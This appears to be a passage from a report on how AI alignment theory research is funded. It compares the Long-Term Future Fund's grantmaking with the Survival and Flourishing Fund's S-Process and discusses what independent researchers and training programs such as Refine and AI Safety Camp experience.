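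The other main objection was that the process favored people the managers already knew, and Habryka partly agreed. He said the managers had turned down some applications with good plans because they had no time to assess the applicant. Checking a stranger properly took 5 to 10 extra hours, and he expected that without that check the average grant would do more harm than good. But he had never dealt directly with the recipients of about 6 of the 14 grants he wrote up. For those, he relied on people he trusted and on the applicants' public writing. He also said EA Funds had chosen the managers for their separate social networks, and that he was the only one of them living full-time in the San Francisco Bay Area.

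One commenter thought that distributing nearly $1 million justified two people working full-time for a month. Habryka replied that very few people with good judgment in this area could take on that much work, because most had other full-time jobs. He also argued that the LTFF already looked at its grants more thoroughly per dollar than almost any other funder in the field. He may well have been right, but the chances of an applicant without connections still depended on how much time a manager could spend on their application.

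Some readers also disliked the $10,000 minimum, which gave people a reason to ask for more than they needed. Habryka defended it with a rough estimate that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer, but lowered the estimate after others found errors in it. By 2021 the fund was making grants well below $10,000.

### Conflicts of interest

In 2019, Zhu recommended three researchers, including Anand Srinivasan, with whom he had founded a software company. Zhu disclosed this in the write-up. Some readers thought managers should stay out of decisions about their friends.

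By 2021 the fund's reports noted when managers recused themselves over a conflict of interest. At least five of the 27 grants in the May 2021 report have such a note. Hubinger, then a temporary manager, was mentoring Shimi, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion on Shimi's grant. For an anonymous $33,000 grant, the managers said there was no conflict but still asked Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI for an outside opinion. Ziegler thought it looked "pretty solid".

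Fund managers could still influence decisions they didn't vote on. Hubinger's mentoring was one of Gleave's reasons for funding Shimi. When the Center for Human-Compatible AI applied for money to pay two engineers, Gleave didn't vote, but he had already told his colleagues that the engineers' work was helpful. Later in 2021, Hubinger evaluated a $17,355 addition to Shimi's grant. Bergal and colleagues include no recusal note for this addition and don't say whether Hubinger and Shimi were still working together.

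In such a small field, a colleague often knows an applicant's work best. Excluding colleagues completely would have left the managers with much less information about people like Shimi, who had few other credentials. As a compromise, the fund let them give information but not vote. This works only if the remaining managers can judge the information for themselves.

In a comment on Bergal's reflections, a former manager said they had not returned to the fund because it moved money "primarily within existing social circles with relatively little supervision", which particularly concerned them after the collapse of FTX. They thought that full-time staff and more structure could help. Zhang agreed that integrity was essential in a chair, and listed as one risk that personal interests might bias a chair's decisions, but expected most people with the necessary judgment to have enough integrity.

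### Slow replies

Between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for a reply. The all-time average was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits. Bergal apologized and took a fair share of the blame. She had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which she still thought had helped the fund find good grants that other funders missed. But the change also meant part-time managers had to track many separate deadlines. The collapse of FTX then brought more applications and made each decision harder.

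In September 2023 a commenter complained that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and that some applicants had to send several emails after that deadline. The commenter wrote that if the LTFF couldn't manage the basics, donors should perhaps look for another alternative to Open Philanthropy. Zhang apologized for the website and called the criticism "very fair". Managers were deliberately holding applications that would have passed the old funding threshold in case more money arrived, which caused some of the delay. Zhang had also put fundraising ahead of answering applicants. New temporary managers and Zhang's own move to nearly full-time work were supposed to speed things up.

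### Experts in the field or experts in grantmaking?

Several of these problems stemmed from a choice about who should evaluate applications. Zhang argued that people who fund a technical field should be quite good at it, though they need not be its best scientists, because otherwise mediocre scientists or people with no technical background would set the research agenda. Zhang therefore wanted the next chair to understand alignment deeply, as the technical field in which the LTFF made the most grants.

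But such people had other work to do. Managers generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week, and many left to concentrate on their main jobs. Bergal wasn't convinced that people doing good research should take on this extra work, and she said her doubts made her worse at recruiting them. The former manager who worried about social circles suggested hiring people with more time and less expertise. This might have helped with delays and with checking references, but it would have been riskier for judging theoretical work.

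In 2025 a critic who had run an AI policy nonprofit looked up the careers of staff at five AI safety funders, including the LTFF, and found no one who had made grants at a conventional foundation. The critic thought this helped explain why these funders relied on informal judgment. Conventional foundations often publish a scoring guide that gives a set number of points for each criterion, so applicants know what matters and evaluators find it harder to favor projects they simply like. The critic would still let evaluators overrule the points if they explained why.

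Zhang's argument for expertise, made two years earlier, is the closest thing to a reply from the LTFF's managers. The managers also shared some criteria. ARM Fund looks for, among other things, a clear account of how the work will help, a good track record, and a use for additional money, but it doesn't assign points for them. A points system would probably have made decisions easier to predict and challenge, but it would not have shown managers how to judge new theory. A scoring guide based on academic citations would have put Shimi at a disadvantage, because his case rested mostly on a literature review he had posted on a forum.

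## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund turn disagreement into grants?

Each of SFF's evaluators, called recommenders, directs part of the money on their own judgment, so an applicant whom most of them would reject can still get a large grant from one who values the work highly. This gives a single enthusiast more influence than at the LTFF, where one high score could raise the average of the managers' scores. Alignment theorists may benefit from this more than most applicants, because experts disagree about whole lines of theory, as MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers did in 2016.

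SFF makes grants through the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that its core has stayed the same since 2021, when he first served as a recommender, except that SFF has added a preliminary evaluation of applications.

### From opinions to dollar amounts

Tallinn chooses the recommenders. In 2021 he asked people he thought would be good recommenders if they were interested, then chose the group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people. The recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise had to stay out of the discussion, and couldn't give that applicant money.

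Each recommender then made a value curve for each applicant they evaluated, showing how much good they thought one more dollar would do at each level of funding. In 2021 the software let recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would stop being useful, and how the curve bent between those two points. The curve was a straight line by default. Recommenders also made a curve for "hold", an imaginary applicant that returned money to the funders for later rounds.

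The 2021 group held four long meetings. The software flagged applicants the members disagreed about, and the members voted on which ones to discuss. They could revise their curves until late in the last meeting. Discussion changed some minds, but the group didn't have to agree.

Tallinn also makes curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. This lets him assign larger budgets to recommenders whose judgment he trusts. In 2021 the recommender with the largest budget directed about twice as much as the one with the smallest, not counting money that went back to the funders. Recommenders don't know their budgets until the end, so their curves have to make sense across a wide range of amounts.

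The software then spends the budgets in turns until they run out. On each turn, it gives $1,000 of one recommender's money to the applicant to whom that recommender most values giving another dollar, given what everyone has contributed so far. In 2025 Tallinn could make some final adjustments to the result, and he is always free to fund applicants that the S-Process didn't recommend.

### A worked example

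Suppose recommenders A and B direct $100,000 each, and the only applicants are a theorist and a group that tests AI models. A values the theorist's first dollar at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls linearly to 0 at $100,000. A values the testing group's first dollar at 6, falling linearly to 0 at $300,000. B thinks the theorist's work is worthless and values the testing group's first dollar at 8, also falling linearly to 0 at $300,000.

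For the first 50 turns each, A gives to the theorist and B gives to the group. Both applicants then have $50,000, and A values another dollar to the theorist and another dollar to the group at 5 each. From then on, A divides the money to keep these two values equal, while B keeps giving to the group.

Here t is the theorist's total and g is the group's, both in thousands of dollars. A values the theorist's next dollar at 10 − t/10 and the group's at 6 − g/50. The budgets run out when t + g = 200, and at that point A's two values are equal if t ≈ 67 and g ≈ 133.

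A funder could instead average the two curves and use the result to allocate the whole $200,000. The theorist's first dollar would then be worth 5 and the group's 7. A funder could also let either recommender veto a grant.

| Rule | Theorist | Testing group |
|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | $67,000 | $133,000 |
| Averaging the curves | $36,000 | $164,000 |
| Allowing a veto | $0 | $200,000 |

Another advantage of taking turns is that recommenders don't need a common scale. If B doubled every number, the first row would stay the same because B would still prefer the group. Under averaging, the theorist's grant would fall from $36,000 to about $15,000 unless the funder corrected for B's larger numbers.

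The method also makes it easier for bad projects to get money. With twelve recommenders, a project that eleven have good reasons to reject needs only the twelfth's support, and the most favorable of twelve estimates is likely to be too high. Tallinn can protect himself by giving less money to recommenders whose judgment he doubts, but other recommenders can't block a grant and can only disown it publicly. In 2025 at least two of them did so for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

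Recommenders could also try to exploit the turn-taking. Suppose B also liked a third applicant. Every dollar A gave to the testing group would make the group's next dollar less valuable to B, so some of B's money would go to the third applicant instead. A could gain by pretending to care less about the group and leaving B to pay for it. Mowshowitz thinks people can't do this without making it obvious, and that SFF is unusually good at getting everyone to act honestly.

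### Speculation grants

An application normally needs one speculator's approval before any recommender considers it. Speculators are people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) trusts to approve fast grants ahead of the main round. Most organizations get the money within a month of approval. Under SFF's 2026 rules, a speculation grant also guarantees that recommenders will consider the application in the main round. Recommenders can add an application that didn't get a speculation grant, but they rarely do.

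SFF tells applicants that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds received a speculation grant. This means that hardly any applications reach the recommenders without a speculator's approval, not that 95% of applications succeed.

Applicants who get past the speculators have good chances. The 2025 round had about 120 proposals, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 organizations with a recommendation. In 2026, about 200 proposals led to 115 entries on SFF's grant list. These figures exclude applicants the speculators turned away, so for a theorist with few connections, the speculator may be a bigger obstacle than the recommenders.

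SFF deducts a speculation grant from the amount recommended in the main round. If the recommenders settle on a larger amount, SFF pays the difference; otherwise, the applicant keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. In 2025, for example, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had a speculation grant of $235,000, while the main round's figure was $85,000. These excesses totaled $590,000 across the round. Speculators also paid out $6.15 million that the recommenders' figures covered, so they seldom gave applicants more than the main round would have.

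### Who paid for what in 2025

SFF divided its twelve recommenders for 2025 into three tracks. The Main Track had six people and no special theme. The Freedom Track had three, who were to look especially for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track also had three, who were to look for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. Applicants could flag their proposals for either theme, but recommenders could fund applicants in any track, and often did, so a grant's track is not a reliable guide to the project's purpose.

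SFF also added an artificial thirteenth recommender, the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Its curves were the average of everyone else's, weighted to give each person equal influence.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Main Track recommenders directed $14.97 million, Freedom Track recommenders $13.99 million, Fairness Track recommenders $1.8 million and the Synthetic Mean Recommender $3.58 million. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million. Its three members directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million per Main Track member.

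This mattered a great deal to three organizations with ties to alignment theory. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact. The third was MIRI, although by 2025 it had moved most of its effort from theory to policy and public communication. The table compares them with FAR AI, a research organization with broader support, and with the Eisenstat Research Program. The Fairness Track gave $170,000 to FAR AI and nothing to the other four.

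| Organization | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean | Total | Matching pledge (included in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS | $17,000 | $689,000 | $0 | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 | $719,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $251,000 | $195,000 | $147,000 | $593,000 | None |

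Freedom Track recommenders provided 98% of the money for PIBBSS, ACS and MIRI. SFF designed the process to produce results like this, favoring "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund". If SFF had required the tracks to agree, these three organizations would probably have received much less.

But the figures don't show that Main Track recommenders thought the work was nearly worthless. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, so they couldn't have given it anything under the conflict rules that Mowshowitz's group followed in 2021. Also, once Freedom Track money had covered most of what an organization could use well, a Main Track recommender who liked the organization had less reason to add more.

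The zeros for the Synthetic Mean Recommender are misleading for a similar reason, since a zero can just mean that a more enthusiastic recommender had already funded the applicant. Suppose the worked example had a third recommender with $100,000 and the average of A's and B's curves. The theorist would get about $83,000, all of it from A. The third recommender would give its whole budget to the testing group, although the same average curves, used alone, gave the theorist $36,000.

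The Main and Freedom Tracks both gave substantial amounts to the Eisenstat Research Program and to the individual theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell, so theoretical work doesn't always depend on one track for funding.

Much of the money for PIBBSS, ACS and MIRI was also conditional. In 2025 SFF introduced matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to match donations from others up to a limit. Applicants chose the deadline and the rate, from $0.25 to $4 for each outside dollar. PIBBSS and MIRI chose a one-to-one match, so to collect their full pledges PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 by the end of June 2026 and MIRI $1,392,000 by the end of 2025. Apart from the pledges, they received only their earlier speculation grants, $20,000 for PIBBSS and $215,000 for MIRI. ACS got $400,000 without conditions.

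The software boosted applicants who accepted matching, because it counted the outside money they would need to raise. Some of the large Freedom Track figures may reflect this boost as well as enthusiasm for the work. A matching pledge can help an organization with supporters raise new money, but a theorist who works alone and knows no other donors may never collect it.

SFF hoped that matching would bring in more donors and make organizations less dependent on Tallinn. It also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was paying for. Value curves suit this purpose because they show what a recommender would do with more money than the round had.

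### What the process rewarded in 2021

Mowshowitz had doubts about the process after his first round. He thought the 2021 round worked more like a series of filters, although in theory taking turns rewards applicants who strongly impress at least one recommender. Recommenders asked whether a project fitted a cause they cared about, whether the people were competent and trustworthy, and whether anything about it seemed harmful or uncomfortable. An applicant who passed could expect money even if nobody was very excited.

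He blamed this partly on having too much money. The round distributed $9.6 million, and he believed that any one recommender, given all of it, would have returned a substantial part. Extra money would have the same effect in the worked example. If A and B had $200,000 each, the theorist would get the full $100,000 and the testing group the full $300,000. Another dollar would be useless to either applicant, so it would no longer matter how much more A liked the theorist.

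Mowshowitz also thought the curves favored large requests. With a straight line, after $500,000, another dollar to an applicant who can use at most $1 million is still worth half as much as the first, while another dollar to an applicant who asks for $100,000 is worth nothing once they have that amount. If the theorist in the example persuaded A that $200,000 would be useful, with the first dollar still worth 10, A would give the theorist A's entire $100,000 budget instead of $67,000, even though the research might be exactly the same. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but he thought they clearly hadn't corrected enough.

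This is awkward for theorists, who mostly need a salary. A group can plausibly say it would hire five more people, but one person working on a definition of agency has fewer believable ways to spend another $500,000.

Projects also did better if their path to impact was easy to recognize. Plans to publish AI policy papers or gain influence sounded somewhat useful to many recommenders, even when the eventual benefit was unclear. Even a vague doubt that someone could carry out a plan could badly hurt the application. Mowshowitz thought this made recommenders too cautious about ambitious work that would probably fail but might matter enormously.

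Finally, he argued that insiders had an advantage. The recommenders had limited time and largely knew the same people, so an applicant's reputation in their circles mattered a lot. It was best to know insiders well without creating a formal conflict of interest. Most of the money in the round went to organizations that openly presented themselves as part of effective altruism, although SFF has no official connection with the movement.

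Mowshowitz isn't an effective altruist and has deep disagreements with the movement, which probably affected his account. But he praised the other recommenders for taking the work seriously and trying to cooperate, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly. The S-Process can only preserve disagreements that the recommenders have. If nearly all of them think alike, an unusual project may get no support, however the software divides the money.

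By 2026 Mowshowitz's complaint about too much money no longer held. He wrote that the applicants were much better than before and that he would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more than the round could provide. A recommender's enthusiasm matters more when the money runs out before every acceptable applicant is fully funded. But a shortage of time had become a bigger problem, and it tends to favor familiar people and projects that are quick to understand.

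### The workload in 2026

Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the six Main Track recommenders in 2026, wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* while the funders were still deciding on the grants. He liked the basic idea of letting several people with different views compete to advise the funders, but thought SFF carried it out badly.

SFF told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but Stein-Perlman says the required tasks alone took much longer. One instruction was to glance at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, about 20 seconds each, and score each from 0 to 4 for how much he wanted to investigate it. He doesn't think he read any application in full, partly because they were so long, and recommenders often used AI summaries instead.

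If all twelve places were filled and everyone had kept to 30 hours, the group would have spent 360 hours on about 200 proposals, or 1.8 hours on each, including meetings. That is roughly half the time per proposal that the LTFF's managers had in 2022 and 2023. Some applicants get far more attention, and many recommenders work longer than SFF asks. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the suggested 30 hours.

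Stein-Perlman's most serious complaint was that the curves didn't always match what recommenders believed. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman objected, the recommender changed some of them. A commenter who thought they might be that recommender said the original curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the criticism.

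He expected matching pledges to cause more errors of this kind, because SFF explained the details only at the end and several recommenders had probably left the settings at their defaults. If he is right, the software could work as designed and still produce grants that nobody intended.

He also thought SFF lacked continuity. Nobody is responsible for following an applicant from year to year, most recommenders are new to grantmaking, and they don't automatically see what professional grantmakers know about an organization. Recommenders also gave too little thought to how soon applicants would run out of money, or to whether Good Ventures would fund the same work anyway.

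The application form was exceptionally long, and the fund held one round a year, with five months between the deadline and the decisions. A project that needs a year's salary before it can start may not be able to wait that long. He believed some promising people never applied.

Ethan Ashkie runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, which develops the software and manages the rounds. He replied to the post with several corrections. Recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could use the software to divide up the deeper investigations. A bug that prevented recommenders from completing the skim affected three proposals, and his team fixed it within a day of hearing about it. The request for a speculation grant is part of the main form, and applicants can leave the urgency question blank.

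Ashkie also pointed out that speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, so some applicants didn't have to wait for the main round. He defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with serious ones for attention. A commenter who was used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where applications can exceed 100 pages, found SFF's form much easier, though it had many near-duplicate questions.

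The corrections make the process sound less chaotic, but they don't do much to address the complaint about time. Forming 50 opinions in 30 hours leaves 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings or the other 150 proposals. A long form is also a proportionately larger burden on a lone theorist than on an organization with fundraising staff, even if it discourages careless applicants.

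Despite all this, Stein-Perlman thought SFF's grants probably produced more than half of the value that a better system could get from the same budget, and that SFF did substantially more good than harm. Mowshowitz called Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid. He said the process was under a lot of strain and nobody could keep more than 200 applications in their head, but his overall view was still positive. Neither is neutral. Mowshowitz received $200,000 from SFF's Initiative Committee in 2024, and he was about to become a paid evaluator for Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform based on the S-Process. Stein-Perlman hoped SFF's funders would move to that platform if it worked better.

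### The 2026 grants

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, about $34 million of the main round's $63.64 million comes from Tallinn, including matching pledges, and about $29 million comes from Moskovitz. Tallinn's share alone exceeds SFF's highest estimate for the round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has given more than its estimate, or more than the top of its estimated range, in every main round since the second half of 2022, according to its own figures. That is good for applicants but makes planning difficult. Stein-Perlman wrote that even recommenders have little idea how much anyone will get, because the funders set the total and divide it among recommenders only at the end.

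The largest amount from Moskovitz is $3,011,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure. Tallinn is adding $178,000 and a matching pledge of $493,000. Two years earlier, according to Habryka, Lightcone could no longer get money from Good Ventures. Moskovitz may have changed his mind about Lightcone, or he may be more comfortable funding it when several outside evaluators recommend it.

Two groups are also to receive grants that are unusually large for theoretical work. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, is to receive $1,019,000, including $1 million from Moskovitz. Simplex, which uses mathematics from physics to study how AI systems represent the world, is to receive $647,000.

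Some organizations' awards changed a lot from the year before. ACS went from $706,000 to $1,580,000, while PIBBSS fell from $1,014,000 to $564,000, most of it again in a matching pledge. MIRI is on the 2026 list only as the charity that receives money for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, though it may not have applied for itself. Both needs and recommenders change from year to year, and SFF warns returning applicants that different people will probably judge their work. A theorist who got a grant because of one enthusiastic recommender may have to convince a different one the next year.

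## How much money reached theorists, and did working alone suit them?

Theorists got a small share of each fund's money. Of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025, about $1.9 million was for people and groups working mainly on alignment theory. The LTFF gave theory a similar share in 2023 and early 2024, and more than half of that went to one person, John Wentworth. Most of the independent researchers the LTFF supported were doing experiments.

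### Counting the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes recipients and amounts but rarely research topics, so any count of theory grants depends on what the recipients are known for. These eight recipients from its 2025 list seem most likely to be doing alignment theory.

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Agent foundations |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Theory of natural abstractions |
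| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 | Research and training in alignment theory |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Theory, often with Wentworth |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Logic and cooperation |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents |
| Live Theory | $128,000 | Philosophical, with a less direct link to alignment |
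| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | Unclear |

The eight recommendations total $1.88 million, or 5.5% of the round. Without the two doubtful cases at the bottom, the share is 4.9%. Wentworth, Lorell and Payor, the only three individuals, account for $690,000, or 2%. The eight recipients could receive about $2.04 million, because Payor and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute already had speculation grants larger than their recommendations.

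A broader definition brings the total to $4.18 million, or 12%, by adding five organizations that do some theory or support people who do: PIBBSS, ACS, the Topos Institute (applied mathematics), the nonprofit ALTER, and Timaeus, which uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks change during training. Including MIRI and AI Safety Camp as well would raise it to $5.99 million, or 17%, but MIRI was by then working mostly on policy, and the camp runs projects of every kind.

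The broader total is also much less certain, because about $3 million of the $4.1 million added was in matching pledges. Among the eight core recipients, only Live Theory had a pledge, for $70,000.

For the LTFF, Zhang and colleagues give a one-line purpose for about 130 grants, worth roughly $5 million, in the 11 months to March 2024. Nine of the grants, worth $375,000 (7.5%), were clearly for conceptual work:

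- $200,000 for a year of Wentworth's research on natural abstractions
- $64,000 for two people looking for mathematical definitions of modularity in neural networks
- $50,000 toward Cole Wyeth's doctorate, on extensions of a mathematical model of an ideal agent called AIXI
- $29,760 for two people who had studied Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once a system optimizes for it
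- $31,000 for three smaller projects, including a workshop

Adding PIBBSS, Timaeus and several borderline stipends brings the total to about $890,000, or 18%. If the 7.5% share from the narrower count held for all nine years of the LTFF, the fund gave theory about $2.6 million, not much more than SFF recommended in 2025 alone. This is a rough estimate, because early rounds may have given theory a larger share.

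Independent research got far more of the LTFF's money than theory did. Roughly 55 of the 130 grants paid individuals to do alignment research outside a job or a degree. These grants totaled about $2.1 million, a little over 40% of the money. Only about 15% of that was for conceptual work, and most of it was Wentworth's stipend. Many of the other independent researchers worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. The LTFF's record with independent researchers therefore comes mostly from funding experiments.

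Some of the LTFF's money also came from Open Philanthropy, the funder that had supposedly passed this work over. The LTFF report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers the previous 16 months, puts Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's money at about 45% in 2022. In 2023, Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. It was therefore partly funding the theorists who had LTFF grants in those years, though it hadn't chosen them.

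### What a stipend covered

Most independent researchers funded by the LTFF got 3 to 12 months of support, commonly 4 or 6, and the median grant was about $35,000. The money was a stipend, so recipients had to pay their own taxes and insurance.

Monthly rates varied a lot. Bart Bussmann got $9,057 for two months, or about $4,500 a month, to find out whether alignment research suited him. The two people studying modularity each got about $8,000 a month, and Wentworth got almost $17,000. Kosoy's stipend was unusually long, at two years. The LTFF paid half of it, $100,000, and MIRI paid the other half.

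Habryka usually started from what a company would pay and took off 30%. He wanted pay high enough that talented people wouldn't all choose industry, but low enough to discourage anyone who mainly wanted easy money with little supervision. He thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration, so a $100,000 salary would correspond to $120,000 to $140,000. Many stipends were well below that. After FTX collapsed, he wondered whether the fund should pay less, even if it lost some talented people.

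Grantees could not count on renewal. The fund supported Logan Smith, who worked on interpretability, for two years, but in separate six-month grants of $40,000. In mid-2023 it put on hold about the weakest 40% of applications that had passed its threshold. The median reply took 29 days, so someone with a four-month grant had to reapply well over a month before it ended to have a good chance of avoiding a gap in income. By then a theorist might have only a better understanding of the problem to show for the work.

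### Freedom and isolation

Wentworth gave the best-known argument for working independently in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He was 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year, and chose his own research agenda. A grant application took him about a day, and the answer usually came within a month. He published mostly on LessWrong and avoided the academic routines he disliked.

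He also thought alignment was especially well suited to independent research. Researchers didn't yet agree on how to describe the problem, let alone solve it, so the field needed people who weren't committed to the approach of a senior colleague or an employer. But without a shared framework, theorists had to keep explaining at length, in writing, why a question mattered and why a method might work, both to get useful criticism and to get paid.

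This is a good argument for letting theorists choose their own questions, but it doesn't show that they should work alone. Wentworth was also writing as someone for whom the arrangement had worked. He left a data science job in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later, so the route was open mainly to people who could go months without a salary.

Bussmann's experience was more mixed. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* (2023), he called the work fantastic because he could spend each day on whatever seemed most interesting or useful. He also found it easier than expected to start contributing. But nobody told him whether he was heading in the right direction or had done enough for the day. He wrote that researchers in this position could feel guilty about taking time off or worry about wasting donors' money. He worked at home for the first month and in a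 local effective altruism office for the second, and said the move made a lot of difference.

He wanted to continue and applied to Lightspeed Grants, which turned him down. He then signed up with a food delivery service to pay the rent while he waited for other funders. Even so, he recommended a two-month trial to anyone considering the work.

A programmer in southern Japan gave up alignment research after four years and explained why in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). Paul Christiano had funded nine months of the research, but the results weren't good enough to persuade him to continue funding it, and the LTFF and another fund both turned the programmer down. The programmer had settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounting, and savings for periods without a grant.

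The programmer mostly blamed their own choices, especially moving between topics and trying to produce results before learning enough machine learning. More money would have helped, but so would a patient mentor who could spot these mistakes early. They also missed the clear feedback of software, which either runs or doesn't, and always doubted that their research was useful.

Newcomers to theory had particular trouble getting feedback. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explains that even established researchers got little feedback on the AI Alignment Forum, and beginners got almost none. The main way to get it was to ask other researchers, but beginners usually didn't know any. A theorist working alone may not discover a mistaken definition until someone else reads it carefully, whereas an experimenter working alone can at least see whether a prediction fails.

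People outside alignment described similar problems. In the EA Forum discussion *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest* …, one participant said short funding was definitely a problem, but working alone was the biggest one. They also missed institutional help such as proofreading, design and promotion.

Some grantees left even though funders had supported them more than once. JJ Hepburn, who ran the charity AI Safety Support until it closed, wrote in *Uncommon career advice* that several people had contacted him about bad experiences with funding, and that some had left their work instead of reapplying. Hepburn himself had run out of money while waiting for a decision, and later realized that he had already given up by then. A fund can easily miss such people because its records show only that they stopped applying.

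Survey figures suggest that people who don't work alone have these problems too. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) reports a survey in which 32% of respondents described loneliness or isolation, 59% described burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The figures don't separate independent researchers from people with jobs, so we can't tell from them whether working alone makes these problems worse.

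One commenter on that post blamed insecure work more than the subject itself. The commenter noted that 63% of past participants in MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had applied for independent research funding as soon as they finished. Of 18 participants MATS followed for five months after their extension, a third were doing independent research and 17% were unemployed. The commenter compared this to being a postdoc, except that postdocs usually have funding for a year or more at a time.

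The LTFF's managers knew about these drawbacks. When they gave $40,680 toward Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford, one argument for the grant was that a university offers more social support and better mental health safeguards than independent research. Many grantees were also less isolated than the word "independent" suggests. At least 16 of the roughly 55 independent research grants mention MATS, usually because the grantee was continuing a project begun there. Theorists had fewer such programs to choose from, and one theorist tried to start one for them.

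### Refine

In 2022 Adam Shimi, whose independent research on goal-directedness the LTFF had funded, started Refine at Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London. Refine was a paid three-month program for people who wanted to develop new conceptual research agendas. Shimi wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy, each with a radically different approach, rather than assistants for existing projects.

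Shimi reports in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* that the first group failed completely by that standard. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

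Shimi gave three main reasons. He had advertised mostly to effective altruists and rationalists, so he got applicants with similar backgrounds and had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist, for example. Every participant lacked at least one trait he thought they needed, such as the ability to generate their own ideas or cope with the strain of independent research. And he spent too little time at the start on existing work and on finding holes in the participants' picture of the problem.

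The participants still published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and met many other researchers, and all five said the program was more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi's score of zero out of five is weak evidence against the method. Even if one participant in ten could develop a radically new agenda in three months, which seems optimistic, a group of five would produce no such agenda 59% of the time.

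He closed Refine anyway, because MATS and other programs were growing and he had come to doubt Refine's goal. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and that he had a promising way to work on it himself.

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has a much lower bar. It is a part-time online program in which teams work on a project for about three months, so people can join while studying or working. Anyone can propose a project to lead. The organizers help research leads write a plan and find a team, and expect them to work actively on the project. Relying on these leads lets the camp grow without competing for the few well-known mentors.

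AI Safety Camp says one of its editions had 130 participants working on 26 projects, on subjects from agent foundations to copyright lawsuits. Linda Linsefors, one of the organizers, accepts projects that have a reasonable plan, a believable explanation of how they could help, and no large risk of harm. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, she argues that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people will find it only if they can follow their own ideas.

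Critics in the same discussion doubted that inexperienced leads could teach inexperienced teams, and pointed to the small number of published papers. They also questioned the judgment of Linsefors's co-organizer, Remmelt Ellen, who believes that safe artificial general intelligence is impossible and had promoted writing on the subject that some researchers considered crankery. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen choose projects separately and that she had chosen most of them. She agreed that the camp's participants were less accomplished on average than those at MATS, but said this was deliberate, since some of them later got into MATS.

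Former participants were mostly enthusiastic. One guessed that the camp did less for each person than MATS but cost about 50 times less. Another, who worked at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought they might never have entered the field without it. But people who stay in a field and comment on its forums are the most likely to remember their first program fondly. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining.

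Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is a better guide because it also followed the careers of people who left. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers, or 7 to 13 people from a camp of 130. An early estimate put the cost of each new researcher at $12,000 to $30,000, less than the LTFF's median independent research grant. The camp's organizers commissioned the study, and Arb Research disclosed that its directors were former participants, though the main investigator worked independently of them.

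These are AI safety researchers of all kinds, so the number of new theorists is probably much smaller. The camp also lasts only a few months, and people who want to continue afterward need a job or another grant.

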